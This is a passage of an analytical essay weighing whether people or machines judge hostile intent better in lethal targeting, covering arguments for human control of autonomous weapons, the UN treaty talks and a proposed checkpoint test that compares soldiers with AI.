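Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. That would explain why experiments found that a passive human judge made trained lie-detection software worse. It also implies that a human check should help when the task is to work out who attacked whom in a video, because people were far more accurate at this than the best AI system.

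Newer AI hasn't changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers on generative AI. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most of the experiments didn't measure the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so the exact numbers may contain errors. Still, almost entirely different studies gave much the same answer as before, which is reassuring. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task.

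These averages may underestimate what people could learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports that only ten of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis included conditions that told participants the right answer after each case. When the AI explained its output and participants got this feedback, the person and the AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by about 0.3 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they tended to fall short of it by about the same amount. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain this result. Even if feedback does help, soldiers who judge hostile intent seldom get it.

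### When a check is worth having

Signal detection theory can put a limit on how much a second judge could add. If the person's errors are independent of the machine's and somebody weighs the two judgments in the best possible way, then

combined d′ = √(machine's d′² + person's d′²)

Trained lie-detection software has a d′ of about 1.3 and an accuracy of 74%. Adding a passive human judge with a d′ of 0.20 would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point, while adding a trained interviewer with a d′ of 1.05 would raise it to about 80%. So a check by someone with little ability adds almost nothing even in ideal conditions, and it can greatly reduce accuracy if that person has the final say.

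The interviewer's advantage also depends on the interviewer and the machine making different mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the combination would reach only about 75%. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgments may be correlated because both rely on the same data or assumptions. The best remedy is to give the reviewer information the machine doesn't have, such as an answer to a question or a report from someone on the ground, which is much more useful than a second look at the same video.

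How the two judgments are combined also matters. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments has a good record. A reviewer could record a verdict before seeing the machine's, and a formula could then weigh both. This would guard against the reviewer deferring to the machine or carelessly overruling it. But it would also take the final decision away from the reviewer, so it would not work if the aim is to have a person accountable for that decision.

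A reviewer needs enough time to obtain the extra information and act on it. The Tornado's crew might have survived if the Patriot operators had had ten minutes to ask who was flying there. Extra time helps much less if the reviewer can only keep looking at the same symbol.

Finally, a reviewer must be able to reject the machine's verdict. In 1983 Soviet warning systems reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the response, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. His doubts would have been useless if he had been obliged to act on the warning. But the people who made Kleinberg and Verschuere's software far less accurate were also completely free to reject its verdicts. An organisation that gives reviewers this power should therefore record how often their rejections are right, wherever it can find out.

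## Which arguments for a human in the loop depend on human accuracy?

The argument that a person will protect civilians and surrendering soldiers better than a machine depends on human accuracy. Other arguments, from responsibility, dignity, refusal, slower escalation and repeated errors, don't require people to judge intent better than machines, though several require people to be good at something else.

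### The accuracy argument

Human Rights Watch's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell fighters from the civilians around them, because the weapons couldn't interpret subtle cues. The group's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) makes the same point about clues to people's intentions, and predicts that the weapons would do badly in confusing settings such as protests.

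The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention once somebody has activated it. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile, such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle, so whoever activated it doesn't know whom it will hit, or exactly when and where. A soldier who was fighting when the weapon was activated may be wounded or surrendering by the time it strikes. To use such a weapon lawfully, a commander would have to judge every possible strike in advance. The ICRC thinks this is difficult if not impossible when the targets are people, because people can move and behave in an infinite number of ways.

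At its strongest, the accuracy argument has four premises:

1. Whether someone is a lawful target can depend on what that person is doing or intends at the moment of the attack.
2. Judging this requires an understanding of context that a target profile can't capture.
3. Machines can't make the judgment reliably.
4. **People make it more reliably than machines do.**

The argument depends on the claim that people judge intent more accurately than machines do. If machines are unreliable and people are worse, requiring a person's approval will lead to more deaths.

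Existing evidence supports the comparative claim for working out who attacked whom but not for detecting lies, and nobody has tested it for recognizing surrender.

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For the rest, it wants human supervision and limits on the targets, area and duration of use, without concluding that every weapon needs a human in the loop. Armies already use most of these weapons against targets such as incoming missiles, in places without civilians. Nobody has to judge a missile's intent, so the accuracy argument for human approval is weaker there, although Patriot systems have shot down aircraft after mistaking them for missiles.

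The ICRC (2022) doesn't rely only on accuracy either. It also gives ethical reasons for ruling out the use of autonomous weapons against people, and it argues that the laws of war place duties on human beings, who must decide whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for the decision. This legal argument could hold even if soldiers often decide badly. But a commander who activates an autonomous weapon has also made a decision, so the argument doesn't by itself show that somebody must approve each strike.

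### The soldier in the comparison

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps fear and anger under control. He reviews psychological research on how far real people fall short of this, especially in danger. He thinks the right test is whether a weapon complies with the laws of war at least as well as human soldiers do, and notes that several prominent critics accept that test. He argues that an army would be obliged to use a weapon that passed, because it has a duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

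Heller also argues that soldiers need to read intent much less often than critics suppose. An enemy in uniform is a lawful target whatever he is thinking. A civilian who carries ammunition to the front line loses protection by doing so, regardless of motive. A soldier surrenders by making one of a few recognised gestures, so Heller calls identifying surrender an "object-recognition task".

He is right that the law often depends on visible conduct, but conduct is harder to recognise than an object. To recognise surrender, a weapon must track a sequence of movements and identify the signals that count, and armies disagree even about the white flag. AI systems that easily find weapons in pictures have still confused victims with attackers.

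Heller's treatment of false surrender is stronger. Critics say that a machine could not tell a real surrender from a trick, and he replies that this matters only if people can. His evidence that they can't is weak. He argues that fighters would have given up such tricks if soldiers generally saw through them, but a trick that works one time in ten may be enough for someone willing to die. He also expects a machine to wait longer before firing, since it has no life to protect. Waiting would give it more evidence and allow a higher threshold for deciding that someone is hostile. However, a person operating a weapon from a safe distance has the same advantage, and an army might set a machine's threshold low to protect the troops beside it.

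The disagreement is clearest in an example that Human Rights Watch published in 2012. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting. Human Rights Watch expects a soldier to recognise her fear and their game, whereas a machine might detect two armed people and a third running towards it. Heller replies that software can learn to tell toy guns from real ones, and can translate the mother's words for an army that doesn't speak her language. But he concedes that a human soldier would understand the scene better if the guns looked real and she shouted nothing clear. He thought then that machine common sense was decades away, so this concession may already be out of date. Nobody seems to have tested people or machines on a scene like this.

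Larry Lewis, who analyzed civilian casualties in Afghanistan, similarly draws on military experience in a 2018 report for CNA to argue that governments should judge a weapon by how well the whole targeting process protects civilians, rather than require a person to make the final decision to fire. In the Uruzgan strike, for example, passing on the analysts' report of children might have saved the passengers, but an extra approval just before firing probably would not have.

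Lewis's proposal would keep human checks only where they improve results. Its main weakness is that armies' records are too incomplete to show the results. A government that wants to remove a human check could also claim good outcomes that no outsider can verify. The proposal answers only people who want human control because of its outcomes.

### Did the critics assume good judgment?

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that Heller has attacked a position nobody holds. They know of no criticism of autonomous weapons that depends on people in war being "intrinsically, or even mostly good". They say that lawmakers wrote the laws of war for fallible human beings, and that critics argue these laws suit flawed people but not machines.

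This is a fair reply to the charge of romanticism, but it doesn't support the accuracy argument. Someone can accept that soldiers are cruel, frightened and biased and still claim that they read intentions better than machines, and Human Rights Watch does claim this. That claim needs evidence even if the critics have a modest view of human nature. Schwarz and Renic's own position is less vulnerable to this objection because it is mainly moral. They object that a machine has no idea what a life is worth or what a violent death is like.

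Schwarz and Renic are also right that Heller compares real soldiers with imagined machines. To show how well machines recognise things, he cites a system that sorts photographs of consumer products with 94.78% accuracy and another that identifies some weapons with nearly 95% certainty. According to Schwarz and Renic, the second figure comes from a promotional video for a product that scans for concealed weapons in places like shopping malls. Neither figure is much evidence of how well a machine would recognise things on a battlefield.

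In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) rejects the comparison between humans and machines. Armies mostly plan to combine the two, and much military AI recommends targets without firing at them. Mistakes then come from the combination, because people choose and label the data that a system learns from, and the system's output shapes what its operators believe. Bo cites an Israeli source who told *+972 Magazine* that he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by an AI system called Lavender, just to make sure that the target was male. Comparing his accuracy with Lavender's would not be useful, because he was hardly judging the targets at all.

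Bo also objects that armies do not publish statistics on how often their people misidentify targets, and that there is no agreement on how many errors an autonomous weapon may make before it counts as indiscriminate. This undermines Heller's confidence that machines will do better, and equally a campaigner's confidence that people do better now.

Bo seems to go too far in suggesting that comparisons are of little use. Even if people and machines always work together, someone must still compare a new arrangement with the one it replaces to decide whether it is better.

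### What human mistakes say about machines

Evidence that people judge intent badly does not show that machines judge it well, because a machine may do just as badly where valid cues are scarce. Any claim that a machine is better needs evidence for the particular judgment in question.

A machine that makes fewer mistakes per decision can still do more harm in total. Suppose soldiers assess 1,000 harmless people and wrongly judge 2% of them hostile, which is 20 people. A machine with half that error rate assesses 10,000 harmless people in the same time and wrongly judges 100 of them hostile. If the army would otherwise have sent enough soldiers to assess all 10,000, the machine has halved the number of mistakes. If the army would otherwise have assessed only 1,000 of them, the machine has added 80 mistakes.

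The value of a human check also depends on how much time the person has. Schwarz and Renic cite a report that operators of one American system could approve up to 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. The accuracy of people who have time to think is not the relevant baseline for decisions made at that pace.

### Someone to hold responsible

Human Rights Watch argues that it would be difficult to hold operators or developers responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, because its behaviour is opaque and unpredictable. Lawyers call this an accountability gap. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, so if a weapon kills civilians and nobody intended or foresaw it, there may be no crime for a court to punish.

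Heller replies that the gap already exists. A soldier who destroys a civilian vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, and neither does one whose missile malfunctions without warning. He thinks the gap is an objection to autonomous weapons only if they widen it. Bo accepts that the gap exists but not that it is inevitable, and expects AI to make it worse by spreading control among programmers, data labellers, operators and commanders.

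Low human accuracy doesn't refute the argument from responsibility, since people can answer for decisions they make badly, but it does affect who should answer. Blaming an operator for a wrong decision is fair only if she had a reasonable chance of getting it right. If the video can't show whether a man is armed, the commander who made her decide from it deserves more of the blame. Bo describes research on aviation accidents in which pilots continued to get the blame even though automated systems had taken over more of the flying. A human in the loop could likewise take the blame without having had much control.

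Evidence that human approval doesn't lead to accountability in practice would weaken the argument, and some exists. Bo notes that courts have heard few criminal cases about unlawful attacks of this kind, even though people made the decisions. As of 2025, nobody had faced prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system, so the comparison Heller wants isn't possible yet. Governments could also assign responsibility differently, for instance by making the commander who activates a weapon answer for everything it does.

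### Death by machine

Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that a machine cannot do justice to the decision to kill, "even if it may be more accurate than humans". He concedes the point that defenders of autonomous weapons most want to prove, so no measurement of human accuracy can refute this argument from dignity.

Heller mainly objects that the argument would condemn much of modern warfare. The crew of a B-52 bomber at 25,000 feet know nothing about the individuals below, and most American drone strikes have targeted groups of unidentified men whose behaviour fitted a pattern. Schwarz and Renic answer that a soldier who fires without knowing who is there still understands what it means to kill someone. That is a real difference, but it is hard to see how it helps the person being bombed.

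Another version of the argument concerns how victims feel about being killed by a machine, which can be tested with evidence. Heller discusses data from Yemen indicating that people feared drones more than human attackers, but humans piloted those drones, so the data don't show that autonomy makes the fear worse. He also points out that someone hit by a missile can't tell whether a person or a computer chose the target. If surveys in war zones found that people cared only about the risk of being killed, this version of the argument would be much weaker.

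Accuracy does affect how many civilians would die if we acted on the dignity argument. If requiring human approval protected dignity but led to one extra civilian death in a war, many people would accept it, though they might not accept a thousand. Sparrow believes that autonomous weapons fail to respect their victims, but he concedes that there would be a strong case for one that killed fewer noncombatants than human troops do. Others think such a weapon couldn't be justified however many lives it saved. Heller admits that he can't refute them, because they reject his premise that outcomes should decide the matter.

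To satisfy the argument from dignity, a person must weigh the value of the target's life before approving an attack. Someone who spends 20 seconds checking that the target is male has not done this. Anyone who supports human control for this reason should therefore oppose hurried approval almost as strongly as full autonomy.

### A person who can say no

A soldier can refuse an order to massacre civilians or shoot prisoners, while an autonomous weapon will carry out the attack if its software allows it. A leader who wants to commit an atrocity with soldiers needs many of them to cooperate, but with autonomous weapons he might need only a few technicians.

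Skill at reading intent hardly matters here, because a soldier ordered to shoot a bound prisoner knows the man is no threat. It matters more if the order is based on a mistake about who the target is, since a soldier who can't tell a good target from a bad one will refuse some lawful orders and obey some disastrous ones.

The argument does depend on how often soldiers refuse. The executions of prisoners in Ukraine show that some do not, but nobody counts the times a soldier quietly declined to fire, so the rate is unknown. Evidence that refusals are very rare, or that commanders find someone else to fire, would weaken the argument considerably. Heller doubts the value of mercy in war because the emotions that lead a soldier to spare someone come with anger and stress, which he thinks do more harm than compassion does good. However, an average over all soldiers may miss what matters most about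 refusal, since even rare refusals could be valuable if they prevent the worst crimes.

### Slowing things down

The ICRC lists escalation among the dangers of autonomous weapons. Two opposing systems could respond to each other's movements and turn a false alarm into a battle before anyone understood what was happening. Requiring human approval slows the exchange.

The delay can help even if the person is a poor judge, because more information may arrive. A radar fault might clear, or the other side might telephone. But a delay alone doesn't require a human in the loop, since a programmer could make the weapon wait ten minutes. The person adds the ability to look for new information and act on it, but someone who misreads that information to fit an expectation, as the crew of the Vincennes seem to have done, would waste the delay.

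Studies of crises and war games could weaken the argument for delay if they found that people escalated more than software given the same information. Cases where the delay itself caused a disaster could also weaken it, for example if a missile arrived before anyone could approve an interception. The argument is therefore stronger for starting an attack than for stopping one already in the air.

Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they may make a democracy more willing to go to war, because it can fight without losing its own soldiers. Keeping a human in the loop does little to prevent this if that human is safe in another country, and Heller notes that many other modern weapons have had the same effect.

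### The same mistake a thousand times

Two forces with the same average accuracy can carry very different risks, depending on whether their members tend to make the same mistakes. If one soldier mistakes a farmer's tool for a rifle, the soldiers in the next valley may not, but a software update that causes this mistake in one weapon may cause it in every weapon that has the update.

Suppose that 1,000 soldiers or machines each face an ambiguous situation and have a 5% chance of wrongly attacking. On average there will be 50 wrongful attacks either way. How far the number tends to vary from that average depends on the correlation between their errors, ρ:

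standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

If each of 1,000 decisions has a 5% chance of causing a wrongful attack, the average total is 50. With independent errors, the standard deviation is about 7, so the total will nearly always fall between 30 and 70. A correlation of 0.1 between errors raises the standard deviation to 69. If the errors are perfectly correlated, there is a 95% chance of no wrongful attacks and a 5% chance of 1,000. A thousand simultaneous attacks on a neighbour's troops could start a war that 50 scattered attacks would not.

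Human errors are correlated too. Soldiers share training, rumours and faulty intelligence, and American troops in Iraq became quicker to fire on surrendering soldiers after a few false surrenders. Once somebody finds a fault in the machines, one update can correct them all, whereas the lessons US forces learned at checkpoints in Iraq don't seem to have reached Afghanistan. The argument would be weaker if tests showed that different copies of a system, facing different surroundings, rarely failed together, or that an army could reliably stop them all within seconds.

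This argument can hold even if individual operators judge poorly. Each of the 1,000 weapons might have an operator who can report a suspected fault. If each operator had a 1% chance of reporting a fault when the software is faulty and a 0.1% chance when it is sound, d′ would be about 0.76, and a single operator would miss 99% of faults. But faulty software would produce about ten reports on average, and sound software about one. An army that halted all the weapons after five reports would catch about 97% of faults and stop sound software only about 0.4% of the time.

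This works only if the operators judge independently and somebody counts their reports. Operators who all watch the same misleading display may all miss the fault. The argument is therefore stronger for having many people watch for failures, with the power to stop every weapon at once, than for having one person approve each strike.

### What governments have agreed to

US policy doesn't require a human in every loop. The Defense Department's current directive, from January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify one level for all weapons, and a commander might exercise that judgment when deciding to activate a weapon. Human Rights Watch reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a deal in February 2026 allowing the military to put OpenAI's products to "any lawful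 use", so the limits on that use depend heavily on what the law and the directive require.

International rules are further off. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Formal talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Midway through a Geneva conference in November, 98 countries supported a binding agreement, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (Stop Killer Robots).

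The conference ended on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and that activists blamed military powers including Russia and the United States. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank overnight. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but even the UN's disarmament chief, who called the result a "significant achievement", acknowledged that it could look like a glass half empty. The agreed wording leaves open whether the eventual accord will be binding and what it will say about human control.

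## What would a fair comparison of people and machines look like?

A fair comparison would have people and machines judge the same cases and would score both against something other than human opinion. Self-driving cars have to predict whether a pedestrian at the kerb intends to cross, so driving research has come closest to such a comparison, but it has also shown how easily the test can go wrong.

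### Where the right answers come from

In *PIE*, Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) filmed six hours of traffic from a car in Toronto and asked people about 1,842 pedestrians in the footage: "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" More than 700 people gave 27,630 answers on a five-point scale. The researchers averaged the answers for each pedestrian and rounded the result to yes or no. Their software matched these labels 79% of the time.

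The 79% figure measures how often the software matched human raters' judgments, so it may not have been right about 79% of pedestrians. Rasouli and colleagues thought it infeasible to find out what the pedestrians really wanted, because that would have meant interviewing them on the street. Two of the researchers, Rasouli and Kotseruba, later wrote in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (2024) that the labels are "not ground truth per se". The raters agreed closely with one another, but they could still have been wrong, just as people often agree that honest speakers are lying because they look dishonest.

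Suppose that human labels are right about 80% of pedestrians. A new program is right about 90% of them, and its mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels. The program matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so its score is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

If human labels are right 80% of the time, a perfect program scored against them would get 80%, and one that copied every human mistake would get 100%. The program loses points whenever it is right and the labels are wrong. Such a score therefore can't normally show that a machine is more accurate than the people who supplied the labels.

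*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) offers a partial exception by proving that if raters tend to be right about the same cases, their average accuracy can't exceed the square root of the rate at which they agree. If two raters typically agree on 70% of cases, the average rater is right at most 84% of the time. A machine that matches the majority vote 88% of the time would then beat the average rater, but only if it is usually right when the majority is wrong. Software trained on human labels, including mistaken ones, could easily fail that condition.

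Human answers are the right standard for testing whether AI responds as people do. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, call such AI "human-like" and distinguish it from "human-level" AI, which does as well as people. For example, we should compare software with drivers' opinions if we want to know whether it can predict how drivers will interpret a pedestrian. Testing whether it judges pedestrians' intentions better than drivers do requires knowing what the pedestrians intended, or at least what they did.

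*NightSteps* (Takken and You, 2026) compared predictions with what pedestrians did. Five people and two AI models watched the same 115 two-second clips of pedestrians at night and predicted who would cross. In 32 of them, the pedestrian then stepped into the road. The false-alarm rates and d′ values in the table were calculated from the published results.

| Judge | Correct | Crossings predicted | False alarms | d′ |
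|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 88% | 86% | 11% | 2.3 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 79% | 66% | 16% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 53% | 37% | 0.4 |

People did better than the models here, although five is a small group and stronger models have since appeared. But crossing is an action, and a pedestrian may want to cross and still wait for a gap in the traffic. In PIE, the raters thought that 1,410 pedestrians wanted to cross, and 898 of those did not cross in front of the car. The raters may have judged nearly all of them correctly or said yes far too often, and we can't tell which from the outcomes.

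Some later studies avoid the problem by redefining intention. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models*, a 2026 virtual reality study, labelled people as intending to "cross" or "yield" according to how fast they moved over the next second. This is a sensible way to test short-term prediction, but it again measures an action.

Researchers can fix people's intentions by staging a scenario and giving each actor a goal before the test begins. The US military has already tried something similar. DARPA's *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy* describes a programme, URSA, to help troops tell hostile people from innocent ones in cities. A contractor, Ravenswood Solutions, reports supplying 150 role players to act as "hostiles and non-hostiles" in written scenarios while observers and cameras tracked them.

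Instructions alone don't guarantee that each person is labelled correctly, though. Loconte and colleagues point out that people told to lie may draw on real memories, and people told to be truthful may slip in false details. A staged test should therefore include an act that confirms the person's goal, such as pressing a button that stands for a bomb.

Investigations after real incidents examine judgments made in genuine danger, but they are a poor source of error rates because the investigators know the outcome and correct judgments go unrecorded. They are more useful as a source of scenarios to stage.

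### Which people to test

The choice of human group can decide who wins. On a difficult face-matching test described in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, students scored 82%, forensic examiners 90% and "super-recognizers", who have exceptional natural ability, 97%. Software that scored 88% would beat the students and lose to the other two groups. (There were only seven super-recognizers, and their lead over the examiners could be chance.)

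The right group of people to compare a machine with depends on the claim being tested. An army that wants to replace trained checkpoint soldiers with a machine should compare the machine with those soldiers. Testing lay volunteers as well shows whether training helps. The best performers show how much a person can get out of the available evidence, but researchers must score them on new cases to rule out luck.

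Testing individuals may also miss the mistakes that matter most. A test of the whole team, with its usual radios, reports and chain of command, could reveal communication failures like the one before the Uruzgan strike.

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, add that members of the research team should not take part, because they have fixed ideas about how to do the task. They also criticize a claim, based on a study that tested one person, that software had beaten people at classifying images.

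Readers can only spot such weaknesses if researchers report them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical and biological abilities. Its section on human baselines draws on recommendations by Wei and colleagues, also from 2025, and most of it would apply equally well to judgments of intent. A report should give:

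- the number of people, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them
- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty
- any differences between the human test and the AI test, such as a shorter set of questions for people
- how the researchers got people to perform as they did

McCaslin and colleagues also repeat Wei and colleagues' advice to work out how many participants are needed before starting. The standard covers only reporting, so a report could meet it and still describe a poor baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports from three developers and found that they included many of the standard's recommended details inconsistently and omitted a few entirely. A broader checklist, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), also includes an explanation of why the ground truth is valid, which studies of intent need more than most.

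### What the judges can see and do

If a machine gets radar and a soldier gets a blurred video, a win for the machine may only show that radar is useful. Cavallo and colleagues' classifier, which beat people at reading a reach towards a bottle, had this kind of advantage. Researchers should therefore compare people and machines twice, once with the same evidence, to see which uses it better, and once with the equipment each would have in the field, to see which combination of judge and equipment works better.

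It is hard to give people and machines equal evidence, because people bring a lifetime of experience. Cowley and colleagues dealt with this in their experiment by using meaningless computer-generated objects that nobody had seen before. Doing the same in a test of intent would be a mistake, because defenders of human control argue that experience is what helps people, and a test that removed it would not test their argument fairly. It is better to leave people their experience and give the machine a written briefing on local customs, recent attacks and normal traffic.

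Unlike machines, people get tired and frightened. Researchers who want to know how well people can read intent should keep sessions short and calm. But if they want to know whether to replace a soldier six hours into a night shift with a machine, they should test soldiers at that point in a shift. They should also test the machine in field conditions, with a dirty lens and a poor connection, and give it the same deadline as the soldiers.

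A fair comparison would also give people and machines the same freedom to ask questions, because trained interviewers detect lies much better than people who only watch. Probing can also be nonverbal. URSA's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, described putting out a stop sign to see whether drivers sped past it, according to iHLS's *Tough Dilemma of Urban Warfare*. Route Fifty (2020) describes a similar idea, in which a robotic vehicle could block the view of someone loitering near a base to see whether he moves to keep watching or stays where he is, waiting for the bus. A guard who questioned him might learn more, but might also start a confrontation.

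### Which cases to include

A test needs harmless cases that closely resemble the hostile ones, or judges will score well just by noticing obvious differences. NightSteps is weak on this point because its clips of people who crossed stop when they began to cross, while its clips of the others stop at a frame in which the person was clearly visible. Some people in the second group may not have been close to crossing, which would make the task easier for all judges.

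Face-matching research offers a better model. For the tests in *Selecting police super-recognisers*, researchers used facial recognition software to find pairs of different people who looked alike. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *PSI*, did something similar with pedestrians. They started with more than 70,000 encounters recorded by 110 drivers over a year, identified over 3,000 in which the car and the pedestrian were on course to collide, and sampled 196 of those.

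The mix of cases also matters. About 77% of PIE's pedestrians are labeled "wants to cross", so a program that always gave that answer would score about 77%, close to the software's 79%. Attackers at a checkpoint are very rare, and a soldier who knows that half the drivers in a test are hostile will be much more suspicious than usual. A test with equal numbers of hostile and harmless drivers efficiently measures how well judges tell them apart. Researchers also need long sessions with hardly any hostile drivers, to see how much evidence judges need before they call a driver hostile.

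Testing a machine on familiar cases can overstate its ability. In Cowley and colleagues' experiment, people and software sorted objects into classes. On the hard trials, the software was right 80% of the time and people 72% when the classes had five examples to learn from. With only one example, the software's accuracy fell to 37%, but people's fell only to 70%. In NightSteps, ChatGPT was right about every clip from Tokyo but only 65% of those from Buenos Aires, though with 20 clips per city some of that gap is probably luck. An army should therefore test a machine in a place, and on types of behaviour, that its developers have never seen.

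Finally, some of the actors should try to deceive the judges and earn money when they succeed. They should be able to practise against each kind of judge separately. An attacker who has learned to look relaxed for a soldier may not fool a machine that measures the car's braking, but he might fool it easily once he knows what it measures.

### Letting judges say "uncertain"

If judges must choose between "hostile" and "harmless", their answers don't show who would shoot and who would want another look. In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found that both groups matched faces very accurately. But examiners used the whole of a seven-point scale while super-recognizers leaned towards highly confident answers, a difference that a yes-or-no test would have missed.

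Averaging answers can hide uncertainty too. A middling score in PIE could mean that all the raters were unsure, or that half were certain of "yes" and half of "no". Rasouli and Kotseruba later put the 220 of 1,834 pedestrians with middling scores into an "unsure" class, which helps but doesn't separate the two possibilities. Jing and colleagues kept each rater's answers. Between 9 and 24 licensed drivers watched each video and marked, frame by frame, whether they expected the pedestrian to cross, expected them not to, or were unsure. These answers are still opinions, but they show when raters changed their minds and how much they disagreed.

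A fair comparison must penalize answers of "uncertain", or a judge could use them to avoid every difficult case. At a checkpoint, uncertainty already carries a disadvantage because the car keeps approaching while the judge is undecided.

### A checkpoint test

Suppose an army wants to know whether a machine can judge approaching cars better than its soldiers. It could test this on a closed training ground, with no live weapons and a remote cut-off in every car.

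Before each run, the driver opens a sealed card. An attacker's card tells him to get within ten metres of the barrier and press a button that stands for a bomb. A harmless driver's card gives an address beyond the checkpoint. An attacker who loses his nerve presses a second button at that moment, so that the judges can be scored on what he intended when they answered. Jing and colleagues make a similar distinction between a general wish to cross the road and an intention to cross in front of this car now.

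Actors may be unconvincing at pretending not to notice a warning, so the researchers should arrange for some harmless drivers to really miss it. They could leave a driver's radio on loud, or phone him on a hands-free set just before a checkpoint he isn't expecting. Attackers could choose how to approach and would earn a bonus for reaching the barrier. Harmless drivers would earn one for getting through quickly.

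The first part of the test uses recordings. Someone who hasn't seen the judges' answers pairs each attack with the harmless run that looked most like it. Judges watch at normal speed and hold down one of three buttons, for "hostile", "harmless" or "uncertain", changing their answer whenever they like. A computer records their answers when the car is 150, 100 and 50 metres away. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels from the first of these points to the last in about seven seconds.

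Drivers in a recording can't respond to a warning, so the second part is live. The machine and each team of soldiers face new drivers, assigned at random. Soldiers and machine can use the same signs, lights and lasers, and both follow the army's usual steps for warning drivers. "Shooting" just ends the run. Here "uncertain" means giving another warning and letting the car come closer. Each shift includes many harmless cars and perhaps one or two attackers, and nobody on duty knows how many.

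| Judge | What the judge gets | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Lay volunteers | Recorded video, sound and briefing | Whether soldiers' training helps |
| Trained soldiers | The same | The human baseline on equal evidence |
| Soldiers who did best on an earlier test | The same | How much the best people can get from the recording |
| Machine | The same | Whether it uses the evidence better than people |
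| Machine with its own sensors | The same, plus radar and thermal images | How much of its performance comes from the sensors |
| Checkpoint team, live | Direct view, radio, briefing and warnings | How well the present arrangement works |
| Machine, live | Its own sensors, briefing and the same warnings | Whether it could replace that arrangement |
| Team advised by the machine, live | Everything the team and the machine have | Whether combining them helps |

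The army should then repeat the test at a second site, with drivers from a country whose driving habits are unfamiliar to both the soldiers and the machine's developers. The number of runs needed depends on how the army plans to score them.

### What the test would leave out

Nobody at the training ground expects to die, which limits how closely the test can match a real checkpoint. A soldier who fears a real bomb may be quicker to shoot, and researchers can imitate that pressure only weakly, with noise, fatigue or the loss of a bonus. Drivers wouldn't fear being shot either, so the test would include few of the panicked people whom real soldiers might mistake for attackers. Hired attackers also differ from people who have decided to kill, and no one knows whether real attackers are easier to spot. The test would probably be better for ranking judges who face similar pressures than for predicting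 how many mistakes any of them would make in a war. It could favour people over machines, because it leaves out most of the fear that would affect only people's judgement.

Field trials would be more realistic. Root wanted them for URSA for both ethical and technical reasons, according to Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019). But staged attackers must never approach guards with loaded weapons, and civilians who have to pass a military checkpoint can't freely consent to an experiment. Cowley and colleagues' basic requirements include ethical review, informed consent and the right to withdraw. Researchers could easily meet these requirements with paid actors, but doing so with passing drivers would be nearly impossible.

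The least dangerous option is a silent trial, in which the machine records its verdicts at a real checkpoint but the soldiers don't see them, so its mistakes can't get anyone shot. The researchers would still be filming people without their agreement, and would have to keep the machine's false accusations out of intelligence files. They would also need to decide beforehand what to do if the machine flagged a car that the soldiers were about to wave through. They should warn the soldiers, who could otherwise be killed, even though the warning would change an outcome that the trial was meant to record.

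## Which scores would show that a machine judges intent better?

A machine clearly judges intent better than people if it catches more attackers and flags fewer harmless people. If it does better on one measure and worse on the other, which is better depends on how common attackers are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate the two kinds of mistake or account for these factors.

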